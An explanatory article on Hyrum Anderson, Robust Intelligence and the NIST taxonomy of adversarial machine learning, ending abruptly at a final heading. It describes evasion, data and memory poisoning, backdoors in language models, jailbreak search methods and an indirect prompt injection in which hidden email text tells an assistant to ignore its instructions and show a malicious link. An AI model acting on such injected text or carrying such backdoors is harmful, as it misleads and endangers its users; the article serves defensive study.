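# Hyrum Anderson and Robust Intelligence's role in adversarial machine learning standards

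## Who Hyrum Anderson and Robust Intelligence are, and what counts as a standard

Hyrum Anderson is a security researcher who studies attacks on machine learning systems. He was chief technology officer of Robust Intelligence, an AI security startup, before Cisco bought it in 2024. He and a colleague, Alie Fordyce, co-wrote two editions of the taxonomy of attacks on AI systems published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The company also contributed to two public lists of AI threats, one at the non-profit MITRE and one at the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP). Anderson also co-wrote *Not with a Bug, But with a Sticker*, a 2023 book for general readers.

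Adversarial machine learning is the study of deliberate attacks on machine learning systems and of defences against them. The field began before Anderson started working in it. On Microsoft's *Security Unlocked* podcast in 2021, he said he was not a founding father of the field and credited the people who had been exploiting weaknesses in AI systems since the mid-2000s.

### Anderson's career

Anderson came to security late. He studied electrical engineering at Brigham Young University and then at the University of Washington, where his doctorate emphasized signal processing and machine learning. Cisco's *Hyrum Anderson* page lists MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Sandia National Laboratories, which both do research for the US government, first among his employers. Anderson has described his work at the national laboratories as "situational awareness" for defence.

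He then joined Mandiant, a firm that investigates computer break-ins, in about 2014. (The year is approximate and comes from the *Hyrum Anderson* page on The Org, an online staff directory.) Data science was new to the security business, and Anderson recalled a Mandiant colleague telling him that nobody quite knew what to do with him. About a year later he moved to Endgame, a security software company that Elastic has since bought, and became its chief scientist.

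Anderson became interested in attacks on AI at about the same time. Security companies had begun using machine learning to recognise malicious software, and he asked how an attacker who knew this could evade detection more easily. In some of his research, he used reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error, to produce malware variants that a machine learning detector would miss. He also co-founded the Conference on Applied Machine Learning in Information Security and helped run a yearly contest that awarded prizes for disguising real malware so that it evaded a set of detectors.

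Microsoft hired Anderson around the start of 2020 as a principal architect in the Trustworthy Machine Learning group of Azure, its cloud business. He called the group a startup inside Microsoft. By mid-2021 he led a team that attacked the company's AI systems and built tools to defend them. He joined Robust Intelligence in about 2022 as a Distinguished Engineer. By January 2024 he was its chief technology officer, and he moved to Cisco when it bought Robust Intelligence later that year.

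Cisco lists Anderson as Director, Security and AI Engineering, but the *Hyrum Anderson's Blog Posts* page at Splunk, which Cisco owns, lists him as Senior Director of AI and Security at Cisco. Both titles were online in June 2026. The Splunk title is higher and may reflect a promotion, but neither page has a date that would confirm this.

### Who founded Microsoft's AI Red Team

An AI red team attacks its own organisation's AI systems to find failures before others do. Microsoft's was one of the first at a large company, and Anderson owes much of his reputation to it. Published accounts differ on who started it.

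Cisco credits Anderson with founding Microsoft's AI Red Team and chairing its governing board. Splunk calls him only a "founding member". Foresight Institute's *Hyrum Anderson* page says he "organized" the team and, as chair of the board, oversaw its first exercises on production AI systems. But the author note for Anderson's own book, which the bookseller Abbey's reproduces on its *Not With A Bug, But With A Sticker* page, names his co-author Ram Shankar Siva Kumar as the founder and says Anderson led the team and chaired its board. Siva Kumar also wrote in SC Media's *An inside look at Microsoft's AI Red Team*, "In 2018 I founded the AI Red Team at Microsoft."

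The dates suggest that Siva Kumar founded the team. Microsoft says it was established in 2018 but doesn't name a founder. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025), a paper by the team itself, gives the same year, also without naming a founder, and adds that the team grew out of earlier red teaming at the company. Anderson arrived more than a year after the team was established. His own account of his role is the most modest. He said on Microsoft's podcast in 2021 that Siva Kumar had championed the effort for several years, had led it, and had recruited him to help "co-lead" it.

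The larger claim still has some support. In the same interview Anderson said of his early days at Microsoft, "I was the red team". He was the machine learning specialist working alongside Azure's conventional security testers. They broke into a system and looked for anything that resembled a model, he worked out how to make the model fail, and they finished the operation. The team only later had someone who could do both parts alone, Will Pearce (spelled "Pierce" in the transcript). Bullwinkel and colleagues' count of operations also starts in 2021, after Anderson arrived. The board he chaired governed the team and consisted of executives from across the company, according to Tech Brew's *How Microsoft and Google use AI red teams to "stress test" their systems* (2022). It is therefore defensible to call Anderson a "founding member", but saying he "founded" the team without also naming Siva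 Kumar is probably too strong.

### What Robust Intelligence sold, and why Cisco bought it

Robust Intelligence started in 2019 from research that Yaron Singer, its co-founder and chief executive, was doing as a Harvard professor, according to NVIDIA's *Robust Intelligence CEO Yaron Singer on the AI Podcast*. It sold two products that customers could use separately or together.

The first, AI Validation, automatically tested a model before release by running a set of known attacks and looking for failures such as violent content, leaks of sensitive information and malicious code. The second, the AI Firewall, filtered the inputs and outputs of a model in use. Robust Intelligence used the test results to recommend firewall rules. A sample report in its *Identify model vulnerabilities with AI Validation* lists the top threats to a model, followed by the firewall rules recommended to counter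 them, including rules for prompt injection, personal information and toxic language.

Both products are mitigations, which make an attack harder or less harmful without necessarily stopping it. The company's marketing could suggest more. Robust Intelligence's *We instill integrity in AI-based decision making* describes the firewall as software that wraps around a model "to protect it from making mistakes", and as an idea that people had until recently thought impossible. NIST announced the 2024 edition of the taxonomy, whose authors included Anderson and Fordyce, with a warning that no foolproof method of protecting AI yet existed and that developers and users should be wary of anyone who claimed otherwise. The company did not claim to be foolproof, but its sales pages were less cautious about defences than the taxonomy its researchers had co-written.

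Cisco announced its purchase of Robust Intelligence in late August 2024. It did not disclose the price, and it was already a shareholder, having invested through its investment arm a couple of years earlier, as SiliconANGLE reported in *Cisco snaps up AI model and data security startup Robust Intelligence* (2024). Cisco gave its reasons in *Fortifying the future of security for AI* (2024). Its equipment already carries its customers' network traffic, and a growing share of that traffic goes to and from AI models. By building the startup's technology into its security and networking products, Cisco could inspect AI traffic without customers having to install a separate system.

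An update to that announcement gives 24 September 2024 as the completion date. Another Cisco page gives October, but the dated update is better evidence. Robust Intelligence's technology and staff now form the core of AI Defense, a Cisco security product, and Foundation AI, a Cisco research and development group.

Alie Fordyce, the other company author of the NIST report, works in that second group. Her background is more in policy than in attacking models. According to Cisco's *Alie Fordyce* page, she specialises in products for AI safety, security and policy, and previously researched AI transparency at the Wilson Center, a Washington think tank.

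### The attacks

Four terms recur in all the documents that Anderson and the company worked on.

An evasion attack changes an input so that a trained model gets it wrong. The usual example, which NIST also uses, is a stop sign marked so that a driverless car takes it for a speed limit sign. People also mount evasion attacks without knowing it. In 2021 Anderson gave the example of a user who disguises a forbidden post to get it past a website's moderation system, unaware that the system uses a machine learning model. He added that attackers outside the laboratory were not yet making much use of the sophisticated algorithms in the research literature, because guessing was easier. Four years later Bullwinkel and colleagues reported that in their own operations simple tricks often worked as well as mathematically optimised ones, and sometimes better.

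In a poisoning attack, which comes earlier in a system's life, the attacker tampers with training data or a model so that the resulting system misbehaves. For example, an attacker might slip enough abusive language into a chatbot's training conversations that the chatbot treats it as normal and uses it on customers. Alina Oprea, a professor at Northeastern University and a co-author of the taxonomy, told NIST that controlling a few dozen training examples can be enough.

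In a privacy attack, someone uses access to a model to learn about its training data or to copy the model. This can look like ordinary use. For example, an attacker may ask a chatbot many legitimate questions, then infer from the answers how the model behaves or what its sources were.

Prompt injection is text that makes a language model follow an attacker's instructions. It is direct if the attacker types it, as when a customer tells a shop's chatbot to forget its rules and approve a refund, and indirect if it arrives in material the model reads. Bullwinkel and colleagues describe an assistant that summarises a user's emails. A scammer sends the user an email with hidden text telling the assistant to ignore its previous instructions and show a malicious link. The user asks for a summary, sees the link in the assistant's answer and clicks on it. The attack works because language models often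 have difficulty distinguishing their operators' instructions from the text they are given to read.

### What "standard" means here

In engineering, a standard is usually a specification that a recognised body has adopted and that people can check a product against. The documents covered here are looser than that, and all are voluntary.

Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) intend *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the current edition of NIST's taxonomy, to "inform other standards and future practice guides" by giving them a common language. They do not present it as a technical standard, and they state in a footnote that it establishes no legal standard or requirement and does not have "the force or effect of law". Despite the word "standards" in its own name, NIST has described the document elsewhere as "voluntary guidelines".

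Volunteers write OWASP's list of risks as guidance, and MITRE's is a public catalogue for anyone who finds it useful. Nobody has to follow either of them, or a book on the subject.

Sellers of security products use the word "standard" more freely. Robust Intelligence told customers that its product made it easy to "comply with AI security standards", and gave the OWASP list as its example. Cisco, announcing the purchase, wrote that all the startup's tests and detections corresponded to "industry and regulatory standards like OWASP and MITRE ATLAS". Neither the OWASP list nor ATLAS, MITRE's catalogue, is a regulation. A company that sells tests benefits from using the stronger word, since customers who think there is something to comply with have a reason to buy. But this is also how a voluntary document gains influence. Once a product sorts its results under the headings of a public list,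 the people who read those results start to think in the list's categories, whether or not any law requires it.

Shared names are useful even without legal force. Most of the field calls the email attack indirect prompt injection, but Microsoft's red team calls it a "cross-prompt injection attack", or XPIA. An engineer who searches for one name may miss reports that use the other, and two companies comparing incidents may not notice that they have had the same one. When the 2024 edition of the taxonomy appeared, Anderson told Robust Intelligence (2024) that taxonomies matter most obviously because they "organize our understanding of attack methods, capabilities, and objectives". He saw a further, slower benefit in "improving communication and collaboration in a field that's moving very quickly". Cisco reprinted the statement when the next edition came out in March 2025.

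That second benefit requires people to settle on the same taxonomy, and there are many to choose from. Bullwinkel and colleagues cite thirteen works as examples of the many classifications of AI risks that have appeared in recent years. Their team has its own scheme for describing an attack, but where possible it labels the individual steps with entries from MITRE's catalogues so that outsiders can look them up.

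## The 2023 book "Not with a Bug, But with a Sticker"

Anderson and Ram Shankar Siva Kumar wrote *Not with a Bug, But with a Sticker* for business leaders, policymakers and engineers, and Wiley published it in May 2023. As the title suggests, the book argues that attacking a machine learning system doesn't require a bug, the mistake in a program's code that conventional hacking usually depends on. An attacker can make the system give a wrong answer while its code runs exactly as written, either by showing it a misleading input or by slipping misleading examples into its training data. The book also argues that such attacks are cheap and that the organisations hurrying to adopt AI are unprepared for them.

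### The argument, chapter by chapter

O'Reilly's page for *Not with a Bug, But with a Sticker* lists every section heading, and its online previews show how most chapters begin. The blogger Curtis McHale (2023) published reading notes that give page numbers for many of the book's claims.

Chapter 1 is about misplaced trust. O'Reilly's preview of the chapter, *Do You Want to Be Part of the Future?*, describes Ivan Evtimov standing in a Seattle park with a stickered stop sign, waiting for a car to pass. It then turns to companies that deploy AI for fear of seeming behind the times. According to McHale, the authors cite a review of 415 AI tools for diagnosing COVID, none of which was fit for clinical use. In The CyberWire's *AI: The Promise and Potential Peril* (2023), a podcast interview with both authors, Anderson explained that a model learns to do one thing fairly well, and people then credit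 it with abilities nobody trained it to have. His example from the book was a robot that gives directions. People who rely on it in normal conditions tend to keep trusting it when conditions change.

Chapter 2 covers cruder failures. O'Reilly's preview starts with an animated film in which a family defeats killer robots by strapping a pug to the front of the car, because the robots cannot tell whether it is a dog, a pig or a loaf of bread. The authors contrast this with Evtimov's stickers, which were "specially designed and precisely placed".

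Chapter 3 covers designed inputs of that kind. O'Reilly's *Subtle, Specific, and Ever-Present* shows the field's best-known example, two photographs that both look like a panda to a person, although a model classifies one as a gibbon. McHale also notes an audio version, a recording that sounds like static to people but can make a smart speaker buy something or reveal private information.

Chapter 4 covers training data, and its opening case involves no attacker. In July 2021 a teenager's TikTok video recommended earning money on Prolific, a site where scientists recruit people for surveys. Two weeks later a Cornell student found that 91 percent of the respondents to his survey were female, and a Yale survey of 60 people had only two men, according to O'Reilly's *Here's Something I Found on the Web*. The authors then discuss deliberate corruption, writing that an attacker can poison a model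 by tampering with 0.1 percent of its data and that more complex models are more vulnerable, according to McHale. Siva Kumar told The CyberWire that Anderson and others had shown that $60 was enough to poison Common Crawl, a huge archive of web pages used to train models. He did not say what share of the archive $60 would buy, so the figure shows that an attack can be cheap but not how much damage it would do.

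Chapter 5 is pessimistic about defence. O'Reilly's preview quotes Elon Musk saying in 2019 that blocking adversarial examples was "such an easy thing to do", and the authors reply that experts agree it is hard. Researchers keep breaking new defences, and an attacker's queries look like anyone else's. McHale's takeaway was that a company with a model in its product should assume that someone can compromise it.

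Chapter 6 gives economic reasons for the neglect of AI security. In McHale's summary, software companies compete on features and can't stop to fix old flaws, and nobody has repeatable tests of a model's security. Protection is also uneven. One supposedly good defence worked 70 percent of the time for a white man's face but 17 percent for a black woman's. Technology companies also have more say over AI law than the people the systems will be used on.

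The last chapter is about whether it will take a disaster to change this. O'Reilly's *The Big One* begins with L0pht, a group of Boston hackers who told the US Senate they could make the internet unusable nationwide within 30 minutes.

### The experiment behind the title

The stop sign comes from *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues, 2017), which examined whether an attacker who could touch the sign but not the car could make a model misread it. Earlier attacks had mostly changed digital images by amounts too small for a camera to pick up. A sticker has to work from many distances and angles, and its colours have to be printable.

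They therefore searched for the change to the sign, δ, that made this sum as small as possible:

$$\lambda\lVert M\cdot\delta\rVert_p + \mathrm{NPS} + \mathbb{E}_{x_i}\,J\big(f(x_i + T_i(M\cdot\delta)),\,y^*\big)$$

The first term keeps the change small, and λ sets the weight of that term. The mask M confines the change to chosen patches of the sign. NPS penalises colours that a printer can't produce. The last term measures how far the model f is from giving the attacker's preferred answer y*, here "Speed Limit 45", averaged over many pictures x of the sign. T adjusts the stickers to fit the view in each picture. The researchers ran the search once over the whole sign to find its weak areas, then again with the mask limiting changes to those areas. They printed the result, cut it out and stuck it on the sign.

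The researchers tested two classifiers they had built. One, trained on 17 common American road signs, was 91 percent accurate. The other, trained on German signs with American stop signs substituted, was 95.7 percent accurate. In the stationary test, they photographed the sign from 15 combinations of distance and angle, between 5 and 40 feet away. In the drive-by test, they filmed it with a phone mounted on a car that started about 250 feet away and travelled at up to 20 mph, and they classified every tenth frame. An attack succeeded only if the model classified the clean sign correctly and gave the attacker's chosen answer for the altered one.

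| Change to the stop sign | Classifier | Stationary success | Drive-by success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Printed poster covering the whole sign | American signs | 100% | 100% |
| Stickers resembling graffiti | American signs | 66.7% | not reported |
| Black and white abstract stickers | American signs | 100% | 84.8% |
| Black and white abstract stickers | German signs | 80% | 87.5% |

These rates are high, but the conditions favoured the attacker. Eykholt and colleagues had full access to the models and cropped every picture by hand. When they cropped more or less at random, the abstract stickers' average success fell to 70 percent on the first classifier and 60 percent on the second. They also attacked only classifiers, which label a picture already cropped to the sign. A car needs a detector, which must first find the sign in the scene. *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical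 adversarial stop signs* (2017) challenged their work on this point, and *Adversarial camera stickers* (2019) cited that rebuttal as showing that the best detectors of the time withstood the attack. Eykholt and colleagues replied that an improved version worked on detectors.

No car misread a sign in the study, so Anderson and Siva Kumar overstate the result when they write at the start of chapter 3 that the attack "fooled AI systems in autonomous vehicles". The stickers were cheap, but designing them took a research team with access to the model.

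### Remedies and reception

Most of Anderson and Siva Kumar's advice is ordinary security practice. Anderson told The CyberWire that companies should keep adopting AI, much as they were right to adopt the internet in 1999, but should decide which data a system may touch and what it may do automatically. He also wanted routine automated tests for models, like those programmers already run on software. This advice is sensible, and Robust Intelligence was selling such testing. Siva Kumar warned against relying on secrecy, because an attacker can often succeed knowing "virtually nothing" about a model's internals. He wanted companies to have response teams ready for attacks on AI.

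The book's requests to government are less clear. McHale's notes on chapter 6 record many complaints about incentives and lobbying but no proposed law. The complaints suggest a need for independent security tests and some penalty for failing them, though this is an inference. According to O'Reilly's preview, an appendix gives executives, policymakers and engineering managers five questions to ask teams that build AI systems.

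Much of the praise came from people close to the authors. Ram Shankar Siva Kumar's Berkman Klein Center biography reports that the chief technology officer of Microsoft, Siva Kumar's employer, called the book "Essential Reading". It also mentions praise from industry leaders at DeepMind and OpenAI. McHale, who had no evident connection to the authors, was persuaded that AI systems are brittle but rated the book only a "maybe". He raised an objection that is serious for a book that argues from cases: its sources were on a website, the printed address was dead, and nothing tied a source to a particular page.

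### Were organisations unprepared?

Before the book, Siva Kumar had gathered evidence on this with Nyström and other colleagues at Microsoft. For *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives* (2020), they interviewed the people responsible for building models and for handling security at 28 organisations.

They report the main result in two ways. In the introduction, 25 of the 28 organisations lacked the right tools to secure their machine learning systems. In the findings it is 22 of 25, because three government bodies did not answer satisfactorily. The second figure is better supported, since the accompanying table also lists 22 organisations that did not secure their systems and three that did. The paper has other errors in its totals, as its counts of organisation types and of most feared attacks each add up to 29. Only five organisations had a working knowledge of adversarial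 machine learning, and six were ready to assign staff to it. One security analyst, more worried about phishing and malware, said that it "looks futuristic". The first section of the book's last chapter is headed "This Looks Futuristic".

The survey supports the claim that organisations were unprepared, at least in 2020. It left out startups and covered mainly American and European organisations, most of them in fields such as finance, health care and cybersecurity. Those fields had more reason than most to prepare, so other organisations may have been even less prepared.

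The survey gives less support to the book's use of a sticker as its emblem. When asked which attack would hurt them most, ten organisations chose poisoning, six chose model theft, and none chose a physical adversarial example such as the sticker. Siva Kumar and colleagues suggest this was because the organisations had no cars or drones.

The paper's recommendations are also more specific than the book's known ones. It proposes a public collection of attacks on machine learning, preferably as an extension of MITRE's existing catalogue of conventional attacks. It also proposes severity scores for flaws in models and written plans for responding to an attack.

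### Do real attackers work this way?

The researchers designed the sticker by computing gradients. A gradient measures how much each small change to an input would shift the model's answer, which helps an attacker choose what to change next. Computing it directly requires access to the model's internals.

Five months before the book appeared, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) argued in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* that attackers outside the laboratory use simpler methods. According to their conference slides, the paper grew out of a July 2022 seminar that opened with a survey of practitioners called "Why do so?" One of its case studies is the 2021 anti-phishing round of the evasion contest that Anderson had co-founded, and Apruzzese and colleagues have published the data from that round. A contest is only a partial guide to how criminals behave, since entrants want to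 win and have nothing to lose if a detector catches them.

Evidence from actual crime supports the same conclusion. *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?* (2024) cites researchers who identified more than 9,000 phishing sites that had evaded a commercial detector. Phishers draw on their knowledge of phishing, and their tricks may look little like the attacks in computer vision research. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) reports that Apruzzese and colleagues failed to identify any real-world attacker who used gradients. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) still cites Apruzzese for the absence of concrete evidence of such attacks on systems that watch networks for intruders.

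Such attackers may exist even though none have been found. The 2020 survey found that most security engineers could not detect an attack on a machine learning system, so a sophisticated one might have gone unrecorded. But the phishing sites show why attackers would rarely bother with sophisticated attacks.

On balance, the paper refines the book's case. It weakens the sticker as an example of the usual threat, because Anderson and his co-authors say real attackers avoid that kind of attack. A phishing page on the cover would have been more accurate. The paper also strengthens the claim that attacks require few resources. Doing without gradients is not much of an obstacle either, as *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) describes how an attacker could make random changes, keep whichever works best and repeat. Anderson had made the same point about guessing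 in 2021, so he was not changing his mind.

Bruce Schneier, the security writer who contributed the book's foreword, had asked in *Attacking Machine Learning Systems* (2020) why anyone would design a sticker when they could hack into the computer and swap the labels for "stop" and "45 mi/h". He expected most attacks on AI systems to come through flaws in the surrounding software. Attackers can also combine the two methods, as in Anderson's early work at Microsoft.

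### After chatbots

Anderson told The CyberWire that the book was written "before the ChatGPT effect". Its introduction mentions chatbots in passing, and none of its section headings refers to prompt injection. By October 2023, Anderson was saying that people were thinking most about prompt injection and jailbreaks, which make a model act outside its intended purpose.

The book's warning that attackers need little skill has held up best. Curious users, rather than elite hackers, found many of the most significant jailbreaks and prompt injections, according to an article reposted on longform.social. In the article, Siva Kumar says his team now plans for attackers such as a "teenager with a potty mouth", whereas in 2019 he would have described his job as imitating hostile states. This is testimony from one of the book's co-authors rather than a count of incidents, but it fits what Apruzzese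 and colleagues had argued about simple methods.

Siva Kumar has since sounded more hopeful about defence than in chapter 5. He and the rest of Bullwinkel's team expect prompt injection to become less of a problem, just as buffer overflows, a software flaw notorious in the early 2000s, did. In a passage quoted by the Berkman Klein Center (2025), they describe such flaws as "not eliminated entirely" but "now largely mitigated" by layers of protection and safer design.

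Poisoning attacks can now target an AI agent's memory, which a book about training data could not have covered. The BlueHat Podcast's *Ignore Ram Shankar Siva Kumar's Previous Directions* lists memory poisoning among the real-world case studies in his 2025 keynote. An agent is a model that carries out tasks by itself, and it may keep notes from one task to the next. An attacker who plants false information in those notes can mislead the agent later without touching its training data, so checking the dataset, as Siva Kumar advised in 2023, would not reveal the attack.

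## The NIST taxonomy of attacks on AI systems

NIST AI 100-2 names and classifies the known kinds of attack on AI systems and lists defences against each. Anderson and Fordyce became authors partway through its history, so comparing the versions shows what the document gained after they joined, but not which author wrote what.

### From the 2019 draft to the 2025 edition

NIST published the first version of the taxonomy, a draft numbered IR 8269, in October 2019. It sorted adversarial machine learning into attacks, defences and consequences. Neither Anderson nor Fordyce was an author.

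NIST never finalised that draft. In March 2023 it issued a replacement by Alina Oprea and Apostol Vassilev, a researcher in NIST's computer security division. Oprea and Vassilev covered evasion, poisoning and privacy attacks. They warned in the introduction that large language models could leak personal information from their training data, but they did not classify attacks on generative AI separately.

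Fordyce and Anderson, both then at Robust Intelligence, joined as authors for the first final edition, in January 2024. Vassilev and colleagues now treated predictive AI and generative AI separately and gave attacks on generative AI a fourth possible goal, "abuse". Two authors from government bodies joined for the March 2025 edition, Xander Davies of the UK AI Security Institute and Maia Hamin of the US AI Safety Institute, which was part of NIST.

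| | March 2023 draft | January 2024 edition | March 2025 edition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authors | Oprea, Vassilev | Fordyce and Anderson join | Davies and Hamin join |
| Dimensions of classification | Four | Five | Five |
| Taxonomy for generative AI | No | Yes | Yes, expanded |
| Fourth goal, for generative AI only | None | Abuse | Misuse |
| Section on supply chain attacks | No | Yes | Yes, revised |
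| Reference numbers for attacks | No | No | Yes |
| Sections on agents and benchmarks | No | No | Yes |

The section on agents is only two paragraphs long. Its main point is that hijacking an agent can do more harm than hijacking a chatbot, because an agent can run code or send data out of the system it works in. The section on benchmarks lists public tests such as AgentDojo, which measures how easily malicious text returned by an agent's tools can hijack it.

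In 2024 Vassilev and colleagues expected to update the report "regularly". The 2025 edition says updates will come only "as new developments emerge". NIST's page for that edition mentioned no successor in early December 2026, so the March 2025 text still appears to be current.

### The five dimensions

Vassilev and colleagues classify an attack by the type of system, the stage at which the attack happens, and the attacker's goal, capabilities and knowledge.

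The type of system, a dimension the 2023 draft lacked, is either predictive or generative. The stage is either training, when a model learns from data, or deployment, when people use it. Poisoning attacks happen during training, while evasion attacks, prompt injection and most privacy attacks happen during deployment.

An attacker's goal may be to damage a system's availability, integrity or privacy. An attack on availability stops other people from using the system properly, for example by planting an instruction that makes a chatbot do a long, pointless task before it answers. An attack on integrity makes the system produce a wrong output that the attacker wants. An attack on privacy may expose training data or copy a model. Security specialists usually call this third goal confidentiality, but the taxonomy uses "privacy" for both cases, as researchers in this field tend to do. For generative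 AI, the taxonomy adds misuse, which means getting around the owner's restrictions on a system, such as a chatbot's training to refuse dangerous requests.

Capabilities are what an attacker can control or access. The taxonomy lists four for generative AI: control of some training data, control of the model, control of documents or web pages that the model will read, and the ability to query the model. It lists six for predictive AI. One of these, "label limit", is really a restriction, because the attacker can add training examples but can't choose their labels. For example, an attacker might upload a doctored file to a shared malware database, where antivirus software labels it.

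The last dimension is the attacker's knowledge of the system. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything, including the training data and design. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows little or nothing and uses the system as any customer would. Gray-box attacks fall in between. White-box attacks assume a lot, but researchers study them because a defence that withstands a fully informed attacker should also withstand less informed ones.

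The attacker's capabilities are probably the most useful of the five for a defender. In indirect prompt injection, for example, the attacker needs control of something the model reads but doesn't need an account on the system. Vetting users would therefore do little to stop it, but restricting which outside pages the model reads might help a lot.

### Classifying one attack

Siva Kumar's remark that $60 could poison Common Crawl is based on *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023), by Nicholas Carlini, Anderson and others. The paper describes a weakness in how developers share very large image datasets. Many are only lists of web addresses with captions, and each developer downloads the pictures separately, perhaps years after someone compiled the list. By then some of the domain names have expired, and anyone can buy them and put different pictures at the old addresses.

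Carlini and his co-authors calculated that $60 would have bought enough expired domains to control 0.01 percent of either of two image lists, LAION-400M and COYO-700M. For LAION-400M, that is roughly 40,000 pictures. The 2024 edition of the taxonomy cites other research in which poisoning a tenth of that share, 0.001 percent of a web-scale dataset, was enough to cause targeted failures.

The attack fits the five dimensions as follows.

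1. The system is generative if the developer is training, say, an image generator. The same pictures could also go into a predictive model.
2. The stage is training, and more exactly pre-training, the first and largest part of it.
3. The goal depends on what the attacker puts at the addresses. Pictures that make the model wrong about one chosen subject attack its integrity. Enough rubbish to make the model useless attacks its availability. A hidden trigger that later unlocks forbidden output is misuse.
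4. The capability is control of some training data. The attacker never touches the model.
5. The attacker needs little knowledge. The list of addresses is public, and the model may not exist yet, so this is close to a black-box attack.

The third step also affects the reference number. Data poisoning in general is NISTAML.013, poisoning aimed at particular outputs is NISTAML.024, and poisoning that plants a hidden trigger, or backdoor, is NISTAML.023. A purchase of expired domains could fall under any of the three, so a company would have to work out what the attacker wanted before it could classify the incident precisely.

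The taxonomy's suggested defence follows from the fourth step. Whoever publishes the list can include a cryptographic hash of each file, which is a short fingerprint that changes if the file does. Developers can then discard any download that doesn't match its hash. Vassilev and colleagues warned in 2024 that this might not scale well to some of the largest datasets.

Later work suggests that the number of poisoned documents matters more than their percentage of the training data. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Alexandra Souly, Davies and others trained language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters and planted a backdoor that made them produce gibberish when they met a trigger phrase. About 250 poisoned documents were enough at every size, although the largest models learned from more than 20 times as much clean data as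 the smallest. If this holds for bigger models, the share of the data an attacker needs to poison shrinks as datasets grow. Producing gibberish is fairly harmless, though, and a backdoor for more complicated behavior might need more documents.

### What the taxonomy offers defenders

The 2025 edition reports that many defences against evasion attacks have failed. One pair of researchers got past ten methods of detecting manipulated inputs, and another group defeated 13 published defences by designing attacks specifically for each. Vassilev and colleagues think three approaches have remained effective. Developers can train a model on manipulated examples with the correct labels, average its answers over many noisy copies of an input, or prove mathematically that small changes won't alter its answer. The first two usually reduce accuracy, and the third requires too much computation for large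 models.

Against some privacy attacks there is a real mathematical guarantee, called differential privacy. A training method M satisfies it if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one person's record, and any set of possible results S,

$$\Pr[M(D)\in S]\le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D')\in S]$$

When ε is close to zero, the result is almost equally likely with or without a given person's record, so an attacker learns almost nothing about whether the record was there. The protection comes from adding noise, which makes the model less accurate, so people often choose a large ε to preserve accuracy. The taxonomy gives the example of the 2020 US census, which used ε = 19.61. Since e to the power of 19.61 is about 330 million, the formula by itself guarantees very little at this ε.

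The actual protection may be much better, because the formula describes the worst case. Vassilev and colleagues therefore recommend measuring the protection by attacking one's own model. A common method is to plant invented records in the training data and check whether the model reveals them. Even a small ε would not stop someone from copying the model, since differential privacy protects only the training data.

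### What Anderson and Fordyce can take credit for

Both final editions have a note that the authors contributed equally. Anderson and Fordyce became authors in the edition that introduced the generative AI taxonomy, but this doesn't show that they wrote it, because Oprea and Vassilev were still authors and could have written any of it.

The citations are slightly better clues. The March 2023 draft has a sentence about hackers poisoning data that developers collect from the internet. In the 2024 edition, the same sentence refers to poisoning "at scale" and cites the study on expired domains that Anderson co-wrote. The 2025 edition also cites *Tree of Attacks* (2023), which describes a method for using one language model to find ways past another's safeguards. Its authors include Anderson and Yaron Singer of Robust Intelligence.

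The 2025 edition adds a section on real-world evasion attacks that draws on Apruzzese and Anderson's work on how attackers behave. They found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 web pages that a commercial phishing detector had marked as uncertain. The attackers relied on simple tricks such as cropping, masking or blurring images.

Similarly, the new sections on agents and benchmarks both cite AgentHarm, a test of harmful agent behaviour that Davies co-wrote. These citations don't prove who drafted a passage, since any author may cite a colleague's paper, but they do show that these contributors' research shaped the document.

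The 2025 edition is less novel than Cisco claims. In the company's announcement, Anderson and Fordyce describe "an entirely new arsenal of supply chain attacks", but the 2024 edition already had a section on such attacks, which covered poisoned datasets and malicious models, and it discussed supply chain problems again near the end. The 2025 edition did add material, including research showing that a backdoor can survive both further training by a customer and additional safety training.

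The 2025 edition also dropped a section on file formats for sharing models. Several common formats allow a file to run hidden code when someone opens it, and the 2024 edition noted that security specialists typically rate such flaws as critical. The section is gone because Vassilev and colleagues now limit supply chain attacks to those that exploit the way models learn from data, and leave the rest to conventional security catalogues. That is a reasonable boundary for a taxonomy of adversarial machine learning, but a reader who relied on the taxonomy alone could miss a serious risk of downloading a model. Schneier expected most attacks to come through the surrounding software, which suggests that such a reader would miss quite a lot of attacks.

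### Whether the categories can stay stable

People outside NIST have commented on the taxonomy since its early days. In their 2023 draft, Oprea and Vassilev thank commenters from the US National Security Agency, the FBI, Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, Google and Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute. NIST was only then opening that draft for comment, so these commenters were presumably responding to the 2019 version.

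The 2025 edition replaced "abuse" with "misuse" and changed the category's meaning. Abuse meant using a system for the attacker's own purposes, which could include fraud or spreading malware, while misuse means getting around the owner's restrictions. Some attacks changed category as a result. For example, both editions describe a malicious email that makes an AI assistant send copies of the email to other people, which the 2024 edition lists under abuse and the 2025 edition lists under integrity. A company that had classified its incidents by the 2024 edition would have to reclassify some of them.

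The reference numbers should help, since a number can stay the same when an attack's name changes. According to Cisco, the index was meant to help other documents refer to particular attacks. It lists 23 numbered attacks under five broad categories, but the numbering is inconsistent. Model poisoning has three numbers, depending on the goal and on whether it came through a supplier, while general data poisoning has one number regardless of the goal. Two numbers in the body of the report, NISTAML.016 and NISTAML.017, are missing from the index. Fine-tuning circumvention, in which someone retrains a model so that it stops refusing requests, has no number.

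In June 2025, NIST reported an error on page x, the first page of the index, and left the correction for a future revision. Small errors matter more in an index than elsewhere because other organisations may copy the numbers into their own databases.

The best defence of the changes is that the field was changing quickly. A search for papers on adversarial machine learning from 2021 and 2022 found more than 5,000, and by July 2024 the total since 2021 was more than 11,354. The 2023 categories had no proper place for prompt injection. Vassilev and colleagues also present their definitions as a starting point and do not claim that they are complete. Until a second numbered edition appears, it is impossible to judge whether the taxonomy's numbers will last longer than its names.

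### A vendor among the authors

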